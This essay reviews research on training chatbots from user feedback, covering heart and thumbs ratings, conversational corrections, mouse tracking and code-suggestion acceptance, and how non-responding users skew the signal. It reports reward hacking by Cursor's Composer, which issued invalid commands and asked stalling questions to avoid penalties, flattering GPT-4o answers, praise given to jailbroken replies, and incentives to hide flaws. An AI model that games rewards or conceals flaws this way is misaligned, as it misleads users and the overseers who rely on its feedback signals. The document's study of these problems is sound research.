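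Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages don't mean much, because only differences between reward scores matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the drop of 0.07 at the lower weight implies that raters would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight implies about 56%. The loss was therefore small at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points at both weights. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is a generous reading of these figures.

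The heavily trained version also ended conversations for no reason with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes repeated its farewell every turn to a user who had typed gibberish or "ok". Users often give a heart when a pleasant chat ends, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

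The goodbyes account for little of the gain, though. Even if each extra goodbye had drawn twice the usual number of hearts, the total would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, most likely tone. The new answers were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Thumbs ratings carry a similar risk. Frik and colleagues note that OpenAI listed a reward signal based partly on these ratings among the causes of the flattering answers that followed a GPT-4o update.

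### Whose taste the chatbot learned

In the live test, the training produced the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which had also supplied most of the hearts.

The classifier's effect on everyone else is less clear. Someone who asks Meta AI to convert ounces to grams is unlikely to give the answer a heart, so most such answers enter the data as zeros. The classifier can still learn something from the few factual answers that do get hearts, and Han and colleagues found some that users seemed to have rewarded for being correct. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Given four answers to a factual question, it probably favours the warmest, so the person converting ounces gets a tone that other people chose in very different conversations.

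Han and colleagues report rates per message, so the number of people who gave hearts is also unknown. If a few thousand enthusiasts supplied most of the roughly 100,000 examples with hearts, the reward model reflects a much narrower range of tastes than the size of the data set suggests.

Meta argues for using such data anyway because the alternative is also unrepresentative. Hired raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that the raters' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. This worry is reasonable, since a rater who reads a stranger's conversation about a break-up has to guess what the stranger wanted from it.

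In the experiment, hearts went up while the score based on raters' preferences went down, so raters and heart-givers reward different things. Raters may undervalue warmth that users want, or hearts may not reflect usefulness that users also want. The result fits both explanations equally well. To find out, Meta could show pairs of answers to a random sample of all its users, including those who never press a button, and check whether their choices agree more often with the raters or with the heart predictor. Without such a test, the case for "user feedback" depends on assuming that people who give hearts are representative of users in general.

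Evidence from another Meta product suggests that raters can do better than this argument implies. For the company's AI characters, Nie and colleagues tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the chat. They kept only the predictors for thumbs-up and continuing, and used them only to select training examples. Raters' preferences remained the main reward. Seven of the eight versions they released and tested on users increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

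So raters' judgments can lead to changes that users respond to, at least when the company asks raters about the thing it wants to increase. Predictions of users' behaviour also helped to select the training examples, so the result can't be credited to raters alone. And people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better served by it. Still, the result weakens the claim that raters are too far removed from users to be a good guide. Some of the mismatch between raters and users may come from the raters' instructions, which a company can rewrite.

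### Redesigning the button

If many users don't rate answers because they haven't noticed the button, companies could start by making it easier to find. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Some of the others hid the button until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. A few accepted feedback on their website but not in the mobile version, which excludes anyone who only uses a phone. Products also prompted users for negative feedback more often or in more detail than positive feedback, so praise and complaints don't have an equal chance of being recorded.

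The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees to assess some of these designs, and built the prototype they tested with the thirteen users. They recommend putting thumb buttons in plain view directly below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". After pressing one, the user should see six to eight ready-made categories and a comment box, all optional. The form should also say what will happen to the feedback, thank users, and let them withdraw it within a few seconds. Users should have a separate way to report serious problems.

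Much of this advice comes from observing participants' confusion. Participants mostly preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, which one said had "too many shades of gray". Many didn't realise that they could choose more than one category. They took "Unsafe" to mean a physical danger and rarely thought of online threats such as harassment. Wording like this can bias the data by itself, because a problem will look rare if few people understand the category for it.

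The study gives little indication of whether a better form would bring in feedback from new people. Five of the thirteen participants used eBay's AI features less than once a year, but each participant received 50 dollars, watched a video of a feature, and had to show how they would tell eBay about an imagined problem. This tests whether people can find and understand the form once they have decided to use it, not whether they would choose to use it at home. eBay funded the research and employs two of the four authors, though the other two ran the user tests. The company plans to use a version of the prototype, and could then measure whether new people give feedback.

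Asking for more detailed feedback may even narrow the group of people who give it, because it takes more effort. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with comments on particular passages, participants wrote much longer messages, but some reported a greater mental load, and on average they felt no more productive than with ordinary ChatGPT. All the participants had used chatbots before, and the researchers recruited them through technology companies and universities. The researchers acknowledge that such a demanding study attracts a particular kind of volunteer. Similarly, a demanding interface could produce better data from people who already give feedback while everyone else ignores it.

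Cooper and Zafiroglu think that getting more people to press buttons wouldn't solve the main problem. Each press records one person's reaction to one answer. Users can't use the buttons to discuss an answer with each other, change their rating later, or say much about what the product should be for. Among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments, expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, which the researchers attribute largely to the feature's design. They want companies to hold ongoing discussions with the groups that chatbots affect, which could include people who don't use them.

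That would reach some people whom buttons can't. But the respondents may have cared more about wrong answers and bugs than about ethics, and public discussion is a slow way to find a chatbot's factual errors, such as a wrong tax threshold. Discussions and buttons provide different information, so there is a good case for having both.

The best reason to think a redesign could widen participation is still that 27 of 78 people didn't know they could give feedback, and neither did some inexperienced users in Sharma and colleagues' interviews. This evidence is indirect, because people who learn about a button may still not use it. None of these studies measured whether a new design led previously silent people to give feedback.

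A company could easily test this by showing the new design to a random half of its users, counting how many people in each half rate at least one answer, and checking whether the additional raters judge answers differently. It would need to count people as well as ratings, because a more prominent button might just get more ratings from people who already use it.

Frik and colleagues suggest collecting demographic information about the people who give feedback, so that companies can correct for an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic, by contrast, separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from fifty.

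## Corrections written in the conversation, and other traces of use

Many people who never press a rating button still reply to the chatbot. Someone who writes "no, I meant the other Cambridge" has rejected an answer and explained why, with no extra effort, because they wanted a better answer anyway. But this feedback is ordinary text, so the developer has to find it, work out what it refers to, and turn it into training data.

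### Five kinds of follow-up

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort these messages into five kinds:

- Praise, such as "Thank you!"
- Rephrasing, where the user asks for the same thing again, as in "Actually, I wanted..."
- Pointing out an error and correcting it, as in "No, I wanted..."
- Pointing out an error without correcting it, as in "That's incorrect"
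- Asking for clarification, as in "Are you sure?"

The examples for rephrasing and correcting are almost the same, which gives some idea of how hard the sorting is.

One of the researchers read 300 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English chats left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. They held 101 pieces of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors with a correction, 13 errors without one, and 9 cases of praise. Only the 31 messages that point out an error are clearly pushback. Many of the others could come from users who were refining a request and had no complaint. The researchers aren't surprised that praise is so rare, since users can get a better answer by correcting the model but not by thanking it.

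An earlier scheme also had a category called "Ignore and Continue", for users who pass over an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because it makes sense only if someone has already marked the error. That is reasonable, but it means their scheme has no category for passive users. They do mention an older data set with marked errors, in which a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot contained 48 errors and only 11 pieces of feedback.

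### From a complaint to a training pair

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a complaint becomes preference data. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT how literature is structured and how to write it, then replies to the answer, "could write it more precisely and not too elementary?" GPT-4 labels this reply as dissatisfied and summarises the user's preference for a precise answer that isn't too elementary. ChatGPT's answer becomes the rejected answer. GPT-4 then writes the preferred answer, following the summary and an extra instruction that the response should be safe.

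The user never saw the preferred answer, which is an AI's guess at what they would have liked. Only the other answer in the pair reflects the user's own reaction. The user did see ChatGPT's second attempt and wrote "This is great! Thanks!", but the training pair doesn't include that attempt. GPT-4 compared the two answers in a sample of 500 pairs and rated the preferred answer as a better fit for the user's wishes in a little over 70% of them. The researchers kept the remaining pairs too.

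The user in this example was refining the work and never said that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 counts the request as dissatisfaction because its checklist includes requests for revision. An AI derived the original checklist from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, so the users who gave ratings also influenced how the system interprets everyone else's messages.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat. About 13% contained a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and the method produced a data set of 20,281 pairs. A user who found the first answer too elementary and closed the window would have contributed nothing to it.

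### How much feedback there is, and how much a program finds

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked how much feedback such methods overlook. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat.

Feedback was very common, and most of it was negative. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. The LMSYS figures are probably too high for ordinary conversations, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in these chats. Also, people still writing at the fifth message probably haven't yet got what they wanted, or enjoy polishing the result.

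These rates also depend heavily on how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short. By their count, about 92% of follow-up messages in the WildChat sample were feedback. Another team, whose training method is described below, used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages, and its figures work out to about 45% of follow-ups. Shi and colleagues, who counted conversations rather than messages, found a signal in only 13%. The 34 conversations may be unusual, but most of the gap probably comes from what each team counts as a complaint.

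Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the feedback they had labelled by hand. With their improved instructions, it found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69%. A company that relies on a detector like this misses most of the objections users write. It probably misses polite or indirect objections more often than blunt ones, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

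The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, with the user encouraging it along the way. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from these users too. WildChat users, however, were mostly doing everyday tasks, and the requests behind their praise were of higher quality than average. Satisfied users who never say thank you add no praise to the data to offset the praise from jailbreakers.

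### Whether the corrections help

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more if it gets the content of a complaint as well as the fact that someone complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the request and the complaint in one version, and only the request in another. For comparison, they also had it answer randomly chosen requests. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. The table gives the results for WildChat. The short questions come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written by people, and the long ones from WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users.

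| Training data | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave both models their best results on short questions. On long ones, it gave the worst results of the three kinds of training and left Vicuna below its starting point. Complaints from LMSYS helped less. On short questions, they improved Vicuna a little and had no effect on Mistral, and on long ones both models again did worse than with the other new answers. The researchers suggest that users already spell out what they want in the long requests, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes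 follows clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to this work in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the corrections are useful and that the AI judges fail to notice. They had a model plant errors in good answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one. Even a bare statement that something was wrong raised the share by 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so users who can't explain a mistake can still contribute.

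With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. In the cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two answers picked the fixed one 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker. It often preferred answers that had better style but still contained the mistake.

The planted errors are convincing evidence that corrections contain information a model lacks. The results on real complaints are weaker evidence, because an AI judged whether each new answer had addressed the complaint. This favours answers from a model that had seen the complaint, even if the user was wrong. The AI's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). The models were revising answers, not training on them, so the study doesn't overturn the result on long questions. But it does give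 a good reason to distrust any AI judge that hasn't seen what the user asked for.

The reply also addresses how many corrections should apply to other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad answer. An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of real complaints should change the answer for all future users who ask the same thing. If a developer trains on the rest as general corrections, the model will answer silent users according to the tastes of those who spoke up.

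### Which users the newer methods admit

Several newer methods learn from the same public conversations but select different people from them.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around dissatisfied users because they outnumber satisfied ones. In the WildFeedback labels it uses, about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Training begins with 491 cases in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision, which provide ready-made pairs of rejected and preferred answers. After that, each answer that drew a complaint is used as the rejected answer, and the model in training is given the complaint and writes a new answer, which is used as the preferred one. The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward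 model. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers.

After two rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had raised its WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers reduces that gain from about nine points to three. A rival method that used praised answers as the preferred ones made the model much worse. But the praised answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse than what the new model could write, so this result doesn't show that praise is useless. DRIFT's main training stage leaves out everyone who praised an answer or said nothing about it.

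In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from individual users rather than single complaints. They used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, 26.5% were further attempts that included some feedback, 4.8% repeated the same prompt, and 1.25% were praise. They kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and had a model summarise each person's preferences in a short "persona".

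They used the personas in two ways. In one, the model rewrites an answer in line with the user's follow-up, and the rewrite and the original form a pair. In the other, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that has read the persona picks the best and the worst. The second way can use a request even if the user never reacted to the original answer. But the persona still comes from what the same person said elsewhere, and someone who never says much would leave little to summarise.

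An AI judge, asked to imagine how each user would rate the answers, preferred the starting model's answers to ChatGPT's originals 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and training on persona-based choices raised it to 51.3%. Training on rewrites made without the user's follow-up reached 46.3%, so the users' words account for about six points of the twenty-point gain. The test covered only 100 users who had at least ten conversations and gave plenty of feedback, so it did not measure the effect for users who rarely give feedback.

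The same study includes a rare direct test of whether it matters who supplies the corrections. The researchers trained one model on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from ten users. The model trained on more users did better. So a given number of corrections is less useful for training when it comes from a few enthusiasts than when it comes from many users, leaving aside whether the larger group is representative.

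Quality control also affects which corrections are kept. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One of the filters discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, so it can reject a change the user asked for. If reward models overlook real fixes as often as the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' reply did, the filter could be discarding some of the most valuable corrections. Nobody has checked this, and a reward model that is given the persona may do better.

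Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without any label for satisfaction and learn from whatever the user writes next. Their method asks how the model's view of its own answer changes once it has seen the follow-up. For each word (strictly, each token) of the answer, it computes

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{conversation and follow-up})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{conversation})}$$

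In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the word "water" a probability of 60% before reading the complaint and 10% after. Then $A_i$ is the logarithm of 1/6, or about −1.8, and training makes the word less likely in such answers. If the user had asked for 27 times 4 instead of complaining, the probabilities would hardly have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing.

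This method draws on more people than DRIFT does, including those who just move on to another topic. The researchers noticed that a change of topic sometimes raised the probabilities slightly, so the method treats moving on as neutral or as faint approval. But it needs a next message, so it left out some 6,000 of the about 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback. Training on the rest raised one model's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9%. With an equally large random sample of WildChat, which contains far fewer complaints, the rate rose only to 50.7%, and results on hard maths and coding questions fell a little. Including ordinary users who don't complain therefore does little harm, but it doesn't improve the model much either.

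*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to solving the vegan pasta problem. Its system, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. A factual correction is a "Fix", something any good answer needs. A request for a kitchen analogy is a "Spec", which suits some answers but not all. An unrelated request for a poem is "Null", and the system learns nothing from it. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while Specs train a separate add-on that checks whether the finished answer needs refining.

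The team trained on 15,000 messages of real feedback. For one of its two models, 19% of the parts of the feedback were Fixes, 43% Specs and 38% Null, so only about a fifth of what users said altered the default answer that everyone gets. The other model gained about 4 points on a test of following precise instructions, 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and 1 on new requests from real users. These gains are modest, but the method limits how far one person's taste can spread, which the other methods mostly don't attempt. How the system classifies each part depends on the model's own judgment.

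Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from an AI playing the user. They judged whether the feedback was relevant, specific, diagnostic and actionable, and found it fully usable in 97% of tasks with the simulated user and 50% with real ones. Results with simulated users therefore likely overstate what real feedback would achieve. Jin and colleagues, for example, raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% using simulated users who told the model which step of a maths solution was wrong. Real students who need a chatbot's help may not be able to identify the wrong step reliably.

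### Traces that need no words

A passive user can look very different depending on which trace the developer collects.

Copying is one of the few signals that make an uncritical user count as an active supporter of the answer. A log would show a success even for the hurried interviewee in Sharma and colleagues' study. Developers who use copying as feedback need to correct for who copies and when, and researchers have begun to work on reward models that do so.

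Edits are more informative because they show what was wrong, but chat interfaces rarely capture them. If someone pastes a cover letter into a word processor and rewrites half of it, the chat record looks the same as if they had sent the letter unread.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when a user repeats or rephrases a request, the answers before and after could form a preference pair, on the assumption that the later one is better. If a user puts up with the first answer, there is no second answer to compare it with.

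When a user goes on to the next task, it is unclear whether the last answer satisfied them. In labelling messages to Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues counted moving smoothly on to a further step as satisfaction. They also treated an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user had just complained, and had a "cannot judge" label for the rest. Their example of moving on begins with "Perfect", which makes the user's satisfaction clear, but a programmer who moves on without comment might have fixed the code by hand. Nearly all the methods above also leave out people who leave after one answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the million LMSYS conversations for feedback, their first filter removed two-thirds of them, mostly because the user had written only once.

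*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* looks for a signal that everyone leaves. Its researchers paid 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to ask chatbots about topics they didn't know well. Ten times a second, a web page recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. In 695 of the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used text length, mouse data and gaze data predicted them 64% of the time.

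The mouse data mattered more than the gaze data. Accuracy was still 63% without the gaze data, but fell to 61% without the mouse data. People have to scroll through a long answer, so the mouse data shows how far they read, and they tended to read further into answers they liked. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

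They also trained eight small language models on the predicted choices. Predictions from the mouse improved the answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text. Training on the workers' actual choices improved them by only 0.11. The researchers think this is because a prediction, unlike a worker's choice, comes with a level of confidence, which lets training concentrate on the clear cases.

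This would be a way to learn the preferences of people who never rate or correct anything, but the study only partly tests that because its workers had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds and judge every answer. The researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checks for weak summaries and too little reading, and 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. Even so, some barely read the answers. The model tends to treat unread text as a sign of dislike, so a user who trusts the first line and stops there could look dissatisfied. Phone users also have no mouse to track. The researchers warn that their results might encourage companies to record people's movements without consent, and silent users would be the least likely to notice.

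### Suggestions that programmers accept or ignore

Code editors have the richest record of reactions. As a programmer types, the editor suggests a continuation, which the programmer can accept with one key. Almost every suggestion gets a reaction of some kind. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for the software company JetBrains and 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022.

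Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains on these reactions. Its suggestion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

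$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor sends a new version to users, collects their reactions and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total, and the improvement came almost entirely from interrupting them less.

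Silence means something different here than it usually does in chat. In an open-source version of this set-up, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who studies a good suggestion for eleven seconds, or steps away from the desk, is therefore recorded as rejecting it. Passive users who accept everything inflate approval the most. The JetBrains paper cites research on novices who slowly accept one suggestion after another, and each acceptance counts in the code's favour even if the novice doesn't understand it. An experienced programmer who types the same line before the suggestion appears is either not counted or counted as rejecting it.

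The model also influences which reactions it will get in future. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 records of accepted and rejected suggestions to study what makes developers accept one, with the aim of hiding suggestions they would reject. This spares people some annoyance, but a mistaken prediction is hard to discover because nobody can accept a suggestion they never see. According to Jackson and colleagues, Copilot had such a filter in 2022, and one of its inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If it worked as they suppose, programmers who rejected more suggestions saw fewer of them and so had less influence on the data.

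Cursor now trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. An agent carries out whole tasks, so there is no single key to press. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%. Users who don't review edits improve both figures, because those edits stay in the code and draw no complaints. The team argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. This is true of faults users run into, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

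Cursor also mishandled missing data when training Composer. The model issues commands, such as one to read a file, and the team at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and the team had to change the reward again.

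## What silence is taken to mean

Cursor changed what its model learned by discarding examples with invalid commands, without adding any data. Developers who train on users' reactions make a similar choice when they decide whether to discard examples where the user didn't react. Simple algebra shows the assumption behind each option.

### Liking an answer and acting on it

Suppose a developer treats copying an answer as a sign that the user liked it. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not, let $T$ be 1 if the user is inclined to act on their opinion, and let $Y$ be 1 if the log contains a copy. A copy appears only if the user liked the answer and also acted:

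$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

The developer sees only $Y$. A 1 is easy to interpret, but a 0 could come from someone who disliked the answer or from someone who liked it and had no reason to copy it.

The propensity is the probability that $T$ is 1. If liking and acting are independent for a given prompt and answer, the chance of a copy is the chance of liking times the propensity. Suppose 80% of users like a joke and 5% of those copy it, while 10% like a snippet of code and 40% of those copy it. Users then copy each answer 4% of the time. More data on copying would measure the 4% more precisely but wouldn't show which answer more users liked.

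Complaints work the same way, with dislike in place of liking.

$Y^*$ also measures whether the user liked an answer, not whether it was correct. Potts and Sudhof's definition of invisible failures includes conversations where the user thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer. A method that recovered $Y^*$ perfectly would still count such an answer as a success.

### Why a reaction is missing

How much damage missing data does depends on why it is missing. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, apply a standard statistical classification to users' ratings. In terms of chatbots, it looks like this:

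- Missing completely at random: the gaps have nothing to do with users or their opinions, as when a server fault deletes every tenth rating. The remaining ratings are a smaller but fair sample.
- Missing at random: the gaps depend only on things the developer has recorded. Paying customers might rate more answers than free users, while opinion makes no difference within either group. The developer can then correct the imbalance by giving free users' ratings more weight.
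- Not missing at random: the gaps depend on the missing opinions themselves, as when people mostly rate answers they love or hate. Knowing who has a paid account doesn't fix this.

Reactions to chatbots are very likely not missing at random. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, uses thumbs ratings to follow trends but warns against comparing their absolute rates with ordinary traffic, because users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. That explanation is plausible but not measured. Marlin and colleagues have some direct evidence from music, where about 65% of the internet radio listeners they surveyed said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

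A developer can't settle the question from the log alone, because that would require the opinions that are missing.

### Three readings of one log

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 3,000 are flawed. Accepting users receive 90% of both the sound and the flawed answers, and object to 5% of the flawed ones they receive. Critical users receive the rest and object to 60% of their flawed answers. Nobody objects to a sound answer. The log then contains 2,700 × 0.05 = 135 objections from accepting users and 300 × 0.60 = 180 from critical users, or 315 in total.

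To compare all three readings of silence, suppose also that each group gives a thumbs-up to 3% of the answers it receives, and never to an answer it objects to. That adds 270 thumbs-ups from accepting users and 30 from critical users. The table shows how satisfied each group would appear under each reading.

| Reading of silence | All users | Accepting users | Critical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 96.9% | 98.5% | 82.0% |
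| Non-approval | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Dropped | 48.8% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Share of answers that are sound | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Both groups receive equally good answers, but reading silence as approval makes the accepting users look almost perfectly satisfied. It also labels 2,685 of the 3,000 flawed answers as good. A reward model could still learn that flaws are bad, since only flawed answers draw objections. But on prompts typical of accepting users, a flaw would lower the predicted chance of approval by only 5 percentage points, compared with 60 for critical users. Anything else that affects complaints, such as an answer's length, could easily outweigh 5 points. Critical users receive a tenth of the answers but write 57% of the corrections, so they mostly determine which flaws the developer hears about.

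If silence counts as non-approval, the 315 answers that users objected to get the same label as the 9,385 answers that got no feedback, and the model learns only what draws a thumbs-up (or, in Han and colleagues' data, a heart).

Dropping answers that got no feedback gives the cleanest labels in this example, because every objection is deserved. But it discards 94% of the answers and leaves critical users supplying 34% of the labels. The apparent satisfaction rate also depends heavily on how often users praise answers. If each group gave a thumbs-up to 1% of its answers instead of 3%, the overall rate would fall from 49% to 24%, even though the answers were no worse.

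If the reactions are reliable, this log is consistent with any satisfaction rate from 3% to 96.9%. Counting silence as non-approval gives 3%, and counting it as approval gives 96.9%. Excluding silent users assumes that they would have split between praise and complaint in the same proportion as the users who reacted, which is safe only if reactions are missing completely at random.

### What happens when a developer drops silence

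*Learning through Discernment* tested this option in simulations where a small language model shopped in an online store. Each night, the model retrained on the attempts that a separate judge model rated successful. The judge received the user's request and reaction but not the purchase.

An early version of the judge counted polite messages from users who had given up, such as "thank you so much for trying", as approval. In three of the five runs with this judge, the shopping model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, stopped buying almost anything, and never recovered. A stricter version treated silence, vague remarks and thanks for the effort as no verdict. After two weeks, four of the five runs with the stricter judge scored 53 to 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by a model trained on true outcomes.

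By day 60, though, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, but they had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the model that saw true outcomes. Having so few lessons is an obvious possible cause of the decline, but the experiment didn't test this by including a model limited to two true outcomes a day. Some earlier runs had also held up for two weeks on even fewer lessons.

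Ignoring silence as a signal also doesn't correct for mistaken praise. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the chatbot had really changed their booking or order. The strict judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. All the users were simulated, and real people may be more or less polite, but their reactions can't reveal failures they don't know about either.

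### How the worse model can win

Silence can also mislead a company choosing between two models. Suppose 20% of model C's answers are flawed and users notice half of the flaws, perhaps because its code crashes. Model D's answers are flawed 30% of the time, but users notice only 5% of the flaws, perhaps because they are plausible claims that few people can check. If everyone who notices a flaw complains, C draws complaints on 10% of its answers and D on 1.5%. A company that picked the model with fewer complaints would release D, the worse model. Users would have to notice a third of D's flaws before it drew as many complaints as C.

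An A/B test wouldn't catch this, because random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but one model's flaws can still be harder to see than the other's. A longer test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

In the example, complaints would fall if C had fewer flaws or if users noticed fewer of them. Lowering the share of C's flaws that users notice from 50% to 5% would cut complaints as much as lowering its flaw rate from 20% to 2%. A training process that rewards the absence of complaints therefore rewards hiding flaws as much as removing them.

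### Counting rare reactions for more

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each reaction by the probability that it would appear. Accepting users object to one flaw in twenty, so each of their objections stands for twenty flaws. In the first example:

$$\frac{135}{0.05} + \frac{180}{0.60} = 2{,}700 + 300 = 3{,}000$$

This gives the right total and attributes the right number of flaws to each group. It would also rank the two models correctly, since 10% divided by 0.5 is 20% and 1.5% divided by 0.05 is 30%.

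The propensities are hard to know. In the log, critical users objected to 180 of their 1,000 answers, which could be 60% of 300 flaws, all of 180, or 20% of 900. If the company guesses that accepting users object to 10% of flaws when the true figure is 5%, its estimate of total flaws falls from 3,000 to 1,650. If it guesses 2.5%, the estimate rises to 5,700. To compare the two models, the company would need a separate propensity for each, because applying the same one to both would leave the worse model ahead.

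Even correct weights give an imprecise estimate. If each flaw independently has a 5% chance of drawing an objection from an accepting user and a 60% chance from any other user, the estimate will usually fall between about 2,550 and 3,450. The range is this wide almost entirely because so few accepting users object. If an accepting user objected to a sound answer by mistake, that objection would also count twenty times.

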